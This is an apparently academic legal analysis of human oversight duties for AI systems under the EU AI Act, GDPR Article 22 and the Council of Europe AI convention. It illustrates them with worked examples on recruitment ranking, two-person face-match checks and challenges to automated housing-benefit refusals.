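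Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods of showing compliance to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has trained the overseer and told her about automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a similar check for manual override, confirming that an operator can take control at any time. Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a tool could pass every item even if recruiters never notice its mistakes.

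At the other end, researchers run tests with the people who will oversee the system. They watch these overseers supervise it for a set period and measure whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the same score.

A hypothetical test of the ranking tool shows what this could add. Twenty recruiters each review 50 rankings, 10 of which contain a planted error. Together they correct 120 of the 200 errors (60%) and wrongly change 80 of the 800 sound rankings (10%). If 5% of the tool's rankings are seriously wrong in real use, recruiters with the same rates would correct 30 of the 50 bad rankings in every 1,000 and spoil 95 of the 950 good ones. A checklist would not have revealed this problem. Whether the oversight is effective depends on how much harm each kind of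 mistake does, and Article 14 gives no figure for either.

Such tests are expensive and, as Langer and colleagues note, require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether the provider would have to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. A possible compromise is to start with a checklist and add a test with real users if the result is unclear. This would save money, but it depends heavily on what counts as unclear, because a fully ticked checklist looks clear even when the oversight is poor. For a tool that affects thousands of applicants, it seems more sensible to require at least one test with recruiters before the first sale.

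Both methods also need a correct answer to judge the overseer against, and for fairness there may not be one. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system breaks the provider's rule. An overseer might still reasonably judge the selection fair, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics, so the provider's threshold does not settle whether the selection is lawful either.

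Without workable standards, small firms may avoid useful systems because they cannot tell whether they comply. Langer and colleagues also warn that almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

The clause on automation bias has attracted particular criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that it requires the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. Providers may well treat this as a duty to display a notice. The recruiter could read on her first day that people tend to trust software too much and still accept the rankings.

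The clause also addresses only the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer, as deployer, controls the recruiter's workload, her working environment, most of her training and whether she has to answer for her decisions. If an exhausted recruiter approves a discriminatory shortlist, each company can blame the other.

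Another objection is that the Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, although people also make the opposite mistake and distrust good advice. To be safe under Article 14, a provider might fill the screen with doubts about the ranking and push recruiters towards this error. That is harmful when most rankings are sound. At the rates in the hypothetical test, recruiters in real use would spoil about three times as many rankings as they corrected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk, preferring occasional human error to a shift of power to machines. That choice would be defensible, but some of the harm would fall on rejected applicants.

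Laux and Ruschemeier themselves give the best reply to the criticism, based on Article 14(1). The awareness clause implements the duty to ensure that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If a notice does not change how recruiters behave, the provider has not met that duty and must adopt proportionate measures that evidence shows to work. They would extend the argument to employers by reading Article 14 together with employers' separate duty to assign competent, trained and supported overseers. They also want the European standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures improve as the evidence does.

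This is a convincing reading of the Act's purpose, and the draft standard's heading on testing for automation bias suggests its drafters also look beyond notices. It is less certain that a court would fine a provider on this basis, since the clause mentions only awareness. The reply also leaves open how much of the work each company is responsible for. A provider could build in a pause after every fifty files, for instance, but the employer would still decide how many files the recruiter must finish that day.

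Proof would also be difficult. One bad decision cannot establish automation bias, because a recruiter may accept a wrong ranking for other reasons, and reconstructing her working conditions for an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, including what the overseer knew about the bias and how long she spent on each decision. To determine how long she spent, the psychologists would need time stamps, so the provider must have designed the tool to record them.

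## The person who supervises and decisions left to the machine alone

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that buys the ranking tool, as its deployer, to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority for the task and to give them the "necessary support". The overseers must be "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the employer cannot assign a second AI system to supervise the first.

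### The deployer's duties

The AI Act does not define competence, training, authority or support, but each addresses a different problem. A recruiter lacks competence if she cannot judge whether a candidate suits the post, and she lacks training if nobody has told her that the tool misreads CVs with two columns. She lacks authority if her manager has to approve every change she makes to a ranking. Support plausibly includes enough time, access to the original CVs and a technician she can call. Article 14 requires the provider to enable her to understand, question, override and stop the tool, but she can do little of this if she has 400 files to finish by the evening.

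It is unclear how far a regulator could object to such a workload. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so an employer could argue that staffing is for it to decide. A regulator could reply that the word "necessary" would mean little if the employer alone decided how much support was enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes Article 26 among the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and these could help settle the question.

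The same regulation weakened a more general training duty. Article 4 of the Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now requires only measures that help staff develop it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads this as requiring no specific outcome, but notes that deployers of high-risk systems still have the more specific duties in Article 26(2).

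The employer must also use the tool according to its instructions, monitor how it works and keep any logs under the employer's control for at least six months. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The employer must suspend the tool if it has reason to believe that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must then tell the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay.

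Suppose a recruiter notices that the hiring tool rejects nearly everyone with a foreign degree. She can correct the rankings, but the employer has the duty to suspend the tool's use, so she has to get her warning to a manager who can switch it off. If the employer identifies a "serious incident", it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify even if nobody suffers physical harm.

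These duties are lighter for some deployers. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, and police do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

### Oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such public services. The duty does not cover critical infrastructure. A city's personnel department would have to assess the ranking tool, but an ordinary private employer would not.

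A welfare office must describe where its scoring software fits into its work, how long and how often it will use the software, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. The office must also describe how it will carry out the human oversight measures in the provider's instructions, and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. Article 27 does not require the office to wait for the authority's approval.

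The assessment is fairly weak on oversight because it requires a description of the measures but no evidence that they work. The office could write that a case handler reviews every flagged application without mentioning that each handler has 90 seconds per file. It would have to update the assessment if it considered that any element had changed, for example after halving the number of handlers.

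*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard, so national authorities may apply more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. The paper contrasts this with providers' duties, which the Act harmonises fully so that AI products can circulate freely in the EU. If this is right, a member state could require welfare offices to test their overseers before launch, but could not add a similar test to providers' duties.

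### Two people for each face match

Article 14(5) is unusually specific about the people involved. Suppose a football club scans spectators' faces at its gates to find supporters it has banned, and data protection law allows this. The provider's oversight measures must ensure that the club takes no "action or decision" based on a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it.

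The rule prevents a steward from turning a supporter away because of an alert alone, though it does not stop the system from scanning the crowd or raising the alert. If one checker confirms the match and the other rejects it, the club cannot act on the match. Under Recital 73, one of the two checkers may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their separate checks.

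In an illustrative example, the club scans 10,000 faces, of which 10 belong to banned supporters. The false-match rate, here the chance that a person not on the list triggers an alert, is 0.1%. The expected number of false alerts is 9,990 × 0.001, or about 10. If the system also finds all 10 banned supporters, the club receives about 20 alerts and about half of them are wrong, even though the system correctly ignores 99.9% of the other spectators.

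Now suppose that each checker wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches. One checker leaves 10 × 0.2 = 2 false matches. With two checkers, a false match survives only if both confirm it. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which leaves 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 false matches, or about two for every five games the club hosts.

The two checkers' errors may well be correlated, however, because both see the same blurred photograph and the same high similarity score. If *p* is each checker's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss a false match is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so the second checker misses 60% of the false matches that the first one missed.

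| Checks before the club acts | Chance that a false match survives | Expected false matches left, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| One checker | 20% | 2 |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 4% | 0.4 |
| Two checkers with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 1.2 |
| Two checkers who always make the same errors | 20% | 2 |

The value of the second checker therefore depends heavily on his checking "separately". If he can see that his colleague has already clicked "confirm", he may simply agree. The club can hide the first answer, but a bad photograph still misleads both people.

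A second checker also means more correct matches get rejected, because either person can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, one checker misses 0.5 of the 10 banned supporters on average, and two independent checkers miss about 1. The extra misses hardly matter at a football match, but they would matter a great deal in a search for an abducted child.

The example also depends on what the false-match rate measures. The calculation above used the rate for each spectator, but a supplier might give the rate for each comparison between two photographs. If the club's list had 1,000 photographs and each comparison had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, about 63% of innocent spectators would trigger at least one alert (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That would produce more than 6,000 false alerts, too many for two people to check before kick-off.

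### Police and border authorities

The exception to the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities needs a basis in EU or national law, so a police chief cannot decide alone that the check is disproportionate. But the European Commission's copy of Article 14 gives no criteria for what is disproportionate. Some exception is sensible, because an officer may be alone at a remote crossing or a kidnapper may be about to leave a station. But a legislature could also exempt routine checks where a second officer is readily available.

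This exception matters because a wrong match can have worse consequences here than at a stadium, including arrest or removal from the country. On the figures above, using one checker instead of two independent ones would raise the expected number of wrongly confirmed matches from 0.4 to 2 per 10,000 faces. Article 14's other requirements would still apply, as would the deployer's duty to assign a competent overseer.

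Article 5 also bans police from using live remote identification in public places except for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, they may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. Article 5(3) also prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output.

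Article 26(10) applies the same limit to identification from recorded footage. Police generally need authorisation to use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, and they must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. They may never use the system in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a specific missing person. The rule for recorded footage applies from 2 December 2027, whereas the rule for live identification has applied since 2 February 2025.

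An "adverse legal effect" is narrower than the "action or decision" in Article 14(5). Arresting the traveller clearly has such an effect, but asking to see her passport might not. So where the two-person rule does not apply, one officer could probably stop her because of a match and ask who she is.

It is less clear when a decision rests "solely" on a match. On a lenient reading, the officer only has to compare the two photographs and agree with the system. On a stricter one, he needs evidence from outside the system, such as an identity document or a witness. The stricter reading protects the traveller better, since an officer who looks at the same two photographs could easily repeat the system's mistake. Neither article settles the point, and data protection lawyers have argued over the same word for years.

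### Solely automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it already protects the benefit claimant. A separate directive has a comparable rule for police.

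An organisation may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare office that automates refusals will usually need a law that authorises this.

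The EU's data protection authorities say in guidelines revised in 2018 that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. They require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated.

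In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about Uber, which had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The court was not convinced that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. By that standard, Article 22 probably still applies to an employer whose recruiter spends four seconds on each of 1,000 rejections.

The Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of the process in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after the lender received a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had processed her data. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

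The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. SCHUFA's interpretation would have left a gap in the applicant's protection. SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22 because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

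The ruling still allows credit scoring if one of the exceptions applies, and the Court of Justice left it to the German court to examine whether German law provided one. But the ruling makes Article 22 harder to escape by splitting a decision between two organisations. If a contractor scores benefit applications for its own purposes and the welfare office nearly always follows the scores, the contractor may be making the decisions in the sense of Article 22. The main difficulty is the word "strongly". A score that determines 95% of outcomes presumably qualifies, but the court gave no threshold, and a scoring agency may not know how much weight each client gives its scores.

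The European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a separate omnibus on data law. Its draft would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions that permit them. It would also have allowed a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have given companies more certainty, but it would also have made it easier for a lender to automate refusals that its staff could handle.

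Liberties, a civil liberties group that opposes parts of the data proposal, cites the Dutch welfare scandal among the controversies over automated decisions. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The case is an awkward example for Article 22 because officials reviewed the applications that the software flagged, although they could not see why it had flagged them. Stronger rules on meaningful review might have helped those parents more than a ban on full automation.

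The proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR lost support among national governments early in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which covers the GDPR amendments, went to governments on 20 February for discussion a week later. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the proposal. The AI omnibus that became law in July did not amend the GDPR, so Article 22 keeps its present wording unless Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

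### Fines and supervising authorities

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines, and *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the amended text. For larger companies, the limit is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
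| Providers' duties and deployers' duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for assigning an untrained overseer. The lower amount applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. Authorities must also consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how many people it affected and what the company did to limit the harm.

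Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines for certain breaches, but failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment is not among them. Member states must still provide effective penalties for any infringement, so deployers that skip the assessment may face very different consequences in different countries. Each country also decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so the police forces and welfare offices to which many of these rules apply might pay nothing. Under the GDPR, a breach of Article 22 can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

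National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office has exclusive authority over many systems that come from the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. It also supervises deployers within that group, but national authorities still supervise an employer that only buys such a tool. Cooley notes that national authorities also keep the main role in law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance. The AI Office can impose the €15 million or 3% fine for breaches that Article 99 does not list, including a missing impact assessment. It can also impose daily penalties for failing to comply with its decisions.

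### Why the high-risk duties start later

The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to recital 40, technical standards and guidance were late, member states were behind in setting up their authorities, and keeping to the original schedule would have risked significantly increasing compliance costs.

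Lawmakers moved quickly because the high-risk duties were due to start soon. The Commission published its proposal in November 2025. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved the final deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

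Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not reasonably prove compliance without finished standards. A provider that built an oversight interface in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standard appeared. Critics replied that people would have to wait longer for protection from systems already in use. The EU's data protection authorities raised this concern in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026 and wanted any delay to be as short as possible.

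The supporters' argument is stronger for providers than for deployers. A welfare office can give its case handlers enough time and the authority to disagree with the software without a European standard. But it needs the provider's instructions to know what the software gets wrong, and the provider's duty to supply them starts on the same date as the office's own duties.

The delay also gives companies more time to qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market, which covers both providers and deployers. A company that first sells a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same model to private employers for years, and neither the company nor the employers would have to meet the Act's human oversight duties for it.

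## Notice, challenge and human review after a decision

Suppose a city refuses a woman's application for housing benefit. Its software compared tax and address records and counted the salary of a partner who had moved out in March, which put her household over the income limit. The refusal letter gives only "household income above the limit" as the reason. To correct the mistake, she has to find out that the software counted his salary and then reach someone with the power to change the decision. The AI convention is most useful to her at this stage because it requires states to make such decisions open to challenge.

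### Oversight, but not necessarily by a human

Article 8 of the convention requires each state that joins to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. The full text, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), does not require a human to do the overseeing. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty interprets oversight very broadly, to include audits, certification, regulators, technical standards and education programmes. A state could probably satisfy Article 8 by having auditors test the city's software every year, even if nobody ever read a refused application. The explanatory report encourages states to include human oversight but does not require it.

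Article 15 of the Council of Europe convention comes closer to requiring human review. If an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights, those people must have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under the law that already applies. This wording does not mention a human reviewer either, but according to the explanatory report, the guarantees should "for instance" include human oversight, including review of the decision by people before or after it is made. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, much as the AI Act requires of overseers.

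Earlier drafts of the convention went further. The international lawyer Amoroso (2025) traces the negotiators' cuts in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* The first draft, of June 2022, contained a right to human review of decisions that an AI system took or substantially informed. It also required states to offer, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person instead of a machine. Negotiators had removed the right to review by July 2023 and the option of dealing with a person by December 2023. The December draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still included "human agency and oversight" as one possible wording for the preamble, but the final text omits it.

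In spring 2024, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly asked for human review, without success. The drafting group met behind closed doors, so it is hard to establish who objected. Amoroso cites press reports that the United States was the main opponent of binding language.

Amoroso concludes that the explanatory report can help to clarify vague wording such as Article 15's, but that its use of "should" does not make human review compulsory. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that all the parties accept can form part of the context for interpreting a treaty. The report may qualify, since government experts helped to write it and apparently nobody dissented, but it states that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

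Amoroso argues instead that the duty to provide human oversight follows from human rights law in general. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to protect people against foreseeable risks, such as those from dangerous industries. AI systems make strange mistakes because they detect statistical patterns without understanding what they mean. He thinks a person can catch many of these mistakes and no technical safeguard can yet replace that person, so states must provide human oversight.

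The argument depends on whether reviewers catch the mistakes. If they mostly confirm what the software proposes, a state could reply that better testing would protect people more. Amoroso recognises the danger of rubber-stamping and asks for interfaces that support intervention and employers who reward careful scrutiny. His argument seems strongest for review after a complaint, because the claimant can then supply a fact that the software lacked, such as the date her partner moved out.

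### What the claimant can expect

The convention's Article 14, which is unrelated to Article 14 of the AI Act, requires states to provide "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI. This duty applies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already require remedies, and the remedies must be consistent with the state's legal system. To support these remedies, the state must ensure that information about the AI system is documented, that people can use this information to contest decisions, and that they can complain to a competent authority.

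These duties have two thresholds, and each state decides how to apply them. First, the system must be capable of significantly affecting human rights. The Council of Europe lists welfare benefits among the uses whose adverse effects could become human rights violations. A woman who loses her housing benefit may lose her home, so a state would struggle to call the effect insignificant. Second, the right to information needed to contest a decision applies only if the system made the decision or "substantially informed" it. In this case, the software supplied the decisive fact. If it had only sorted her documents, this duty would probably not apply.

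It is less clear what the city must tell the claimant. Information has to go to the bodies authorised to see it, but to the people affected only "where appropriate and applicable". Read alone, this would let the city inform only a regulator, but the next subparagraph requires the information to be sufficient for affected people to contest the decision, which they cannot do without seeing it. A leaflet explaining that the city compares records would not be enough, because the claimant needs to know that it counted a second income. States may restrict information to protect security or trade secrets, but neither reason would normally justify withholding that fact.

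Under a separate duty of notice in Article 15(2) of the convention, states must seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. This would cover a chatbot on the city's website but not software that compares records in the background, so the claimant might learn that she was talking to a chatbot without learning that software had assessed her income.

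She must be able to contest the refusal and, "where relevant and appropriate", the use of the system itself. The first challenge could get her the benefit, and the second could also stop the city from treating everyone registered at one address as a couple. But she would have trouble proving that pattern from her own letter. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". This is a good reason for regulators to have the documentation too, because they can compare thousands of decisions. The explanatory report adds that public interest organisations might sometimes bring complaints.

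A court, a tribunal or another body may handle her complaint, but the remedy must be able to put the situation right. A body that could only express regret would not be enough by itself. The convention does not expressly require the city to pay the benefit while she waits.

The state can also choose whether human review comes before or after the decision. Suppose the city refuses 1,000 applications a month, 100 of them wrongly. If case handlers check every refusal before the letters go out and catch 40% of the errors, they prevent 40 wrong refusals. If the city reviews only the cases where people object, and 20 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants object, reviewers can correct at most 20 errors. Later review needs far less staff time, but in this example it corrects more errors only if more than 40 of the 100 object. Few will object if their letters do not explain what the software assumed.

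Finally, the city may blame the supplier for the matching rule, while the supplier blames the city's outdated address register. Article 9 requires states to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for adverse impacts. The Council of Europe takes this to mean clear lines of responsibility and the ability to trace decisions to particular people or organisations. A state may use civil liability, criminal law or administrative procedures. Article 9 does not determine who must compensate her.

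### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act gives the claimant a more specific right, which she can use against the city directly. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The city would have to explain that the software compared address records and that its finding about a partner led to the refusal, but it would not have to hand over the source code.

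Article 26(11) helps her use this right by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A claimant who does not know about the software is unlikely to ask what it did.

| Question | AI convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The state | The city, as deployer |
| Will she learn that software was involved? | As far as she needs this to contest the decision | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
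| What explanation can she get? | Enough information to contest the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Where can she complain? | A competent authority chosen by the state | The market surveillance authority, if she believes the city broke the Act |
| Can she insist on human review? | Not expressly; the explanatory report recommends it | Not under Article 86 |

An explanation alone does not restore the benefit. Article 86 contains no right to a new decision, so the claimant would still have to seek one under national administrative law or, if no person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, data protection law.

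Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a company had refused a customer a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. That ruling concerned fully automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most when a case handler signs the refusal after relying on the software.

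The claimant may have to wait for this right until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, or possibly until August 2030 if the city's software was already on the market by then.

### Impact assessments and possible bans

A complaint helps one claimant, but the same matching rule may affect everyone who has recently separated. Article 16 of the convention requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate such risks throughout a system's life. These measures must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing the system before first use and consulting the people affected. A state may impose these duties on every organisation that uses AI or only for certain categories of system.

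The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the convention, adopted a method for such assessments in November 2024. It is called HUDERIA, short for an impact assessment on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For the housing software, its four parts would work roughly as follows:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The city examines how it will use the software, how the supplier built it and the conditions in which it will run. It might discover that the address register is often months out of date, and decide that the system needs a closer assessment.
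2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The city consults people whom the software may affect, such as tenants, and groups that represent them. A housing charity could point out that separated couples often share an address on paper.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The city estimates how grave each harm would be, how many people it would affect, how far anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. The city can pay arrears later, but it may be unable to give an evicted family its flat back.
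4. **Mitigation plan.** The city decides how to avoid or reduce the harms and how to provide remedies for the rest. For instance, it could ask applicants to confirm who lives with them before it refuses a claim.

The city would repeat the assessment as the software or its use changed. HUDERIA is more demanding than the impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act in one important respect, because it includes consulting tenants, which Article 27 does not require. But HUDERIA is not binding, and states can adapt it or use another method. It also sets no level of risk at which the city would have to abandon the software.

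Article 16(4) of the convention deals with uses that may be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Each state must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt) or another measure for uses that it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because each state judges this for itself, one government might ban software said to detect lies in benefit interviews while another permits it. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and recommends procedures for reviewing and possibly reversing them. By contrast, Article 5 of the AI Act itself prohibits certain practices throughout the EU.

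### Ratification and follow-up

As of December 2026, the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed the same 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other countries and the EU. Only the EU had ratified. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

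The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once enough signatories have ratified it. If four more signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, ratified it by the end of December 2026, it would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

The EU ratified the Council of Europe convention on 15 May 2026. Parliament had consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, but under the EU treaties, agreements the EU concludes also bind its members.

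Article 27(2) of the convention allows EU members to apply EU rules among themselves on matters it covers, provided they respect its object and purpose. If a German city relied on a wrong address record from Austria, the two authorities would deal with the problem under EU law. If the record came from Canada, and Canada had ratified the convention, it would apply fully between the two countries. This avoids competing rules inside the EU, but it also means the convention will probably change little for most claimants there. It could matter more when a public authority uses software that the AI Act exempts.

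Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will bring together representatives of the states and organisations that have joined. It can recommend how to interpret the convention, consider amendments and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. It has no fixed meeting schedule. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that.

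The claimant cannot take her case to the Conference of the Parties, but her state must have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance with the AI convention, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The Council of Europe accepts that this body may sit within a government department if it is sufficiently independent of the people it supervises. She could also take a human rights complaint through the national courts and eventually to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court rules on the European Convention on Human Rights, not on the AI convention.

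### Are the duties too general to bind?

Amoroso cites critics who argue that the negotiators weakened the convention to win signatures from countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. All four signed, but none had ratified it by late October 2026, so the convention did not yet bind them.

The convention is open to criticism because many articles require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may argue that its existing law is enough. The explanatory report even accepts administrative measures and non-binding guidance as compliance. If a state's only oversight of benefit software is an occasional audit, it would be hard to show that this is not "adequate". The duty to consider bans is weaker still, because it covers only uses that the state itself considers incompatible with its values.

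The Council of Europe defends the treaty's general wording as deliberate. The countries that negotiated the treaty have very different legal systems, and the technology changes quickly, so detailed rules might suit few of them and soon become outdated. States may choose their methods but must achieve the result that human rights law requires. The treaty allows no reservations except for federal states, so a government cannot join and then opt out of Article 14. Stoyanova adds, in an article on the treaty's obligations, that its principles could guide the development of human rights standards. If courts followed this approach, they could give the general wording a more specific meaning over time.

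The defence is convincing on institutions, since a tribunal in one country may protect claimants as well as an ombudsman backed by the courts does in another. It is less convincing on human review, because the first draft gave people a right to it without saying which official should carry it out. A general treaty could have included that right and still left states considerable freedom.

Some duties in the Council of Europe convention are clearer than others. A state that gave benefit claimants no way to complain would clearly breach Article 14, and one that never submitted a report would breach Article 24. Cases are harder to judge when a complaint procedure exists but rarely changes a decision. An outside body would need figures on complaints and reversals to detect this, and the convention does not expressly require states to publish them.

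### Why nobody can appeal against an attack

The driver of the vehicle that a loitering munition destroys has no comparable right to challenge the decision. The AI Act and the AI convention both exclude military defence, but removing those exclusions would not solve the problem. The housing claimant can object because she is alive, the city can disclose its reasons and somebody can reverse the refusal. A ruling after the strike could not undo the driver's death, and an army that announced each target and waited for objections would lose the advantage of surprise.

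In war, the closest equivalent to notice is the warning required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning may give a family time to leave a building, but it gives them no procedure for proving that the building is only a home. Enemy soldiers, who are generally lawful targets, have no right to a warning.

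After an attack, states must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. Commanders must also act against breaches by the forces under their control. These duties leave out many mistakes, because a soldier who honestly misidentifies a vehicle has not necessarily committed a crime.

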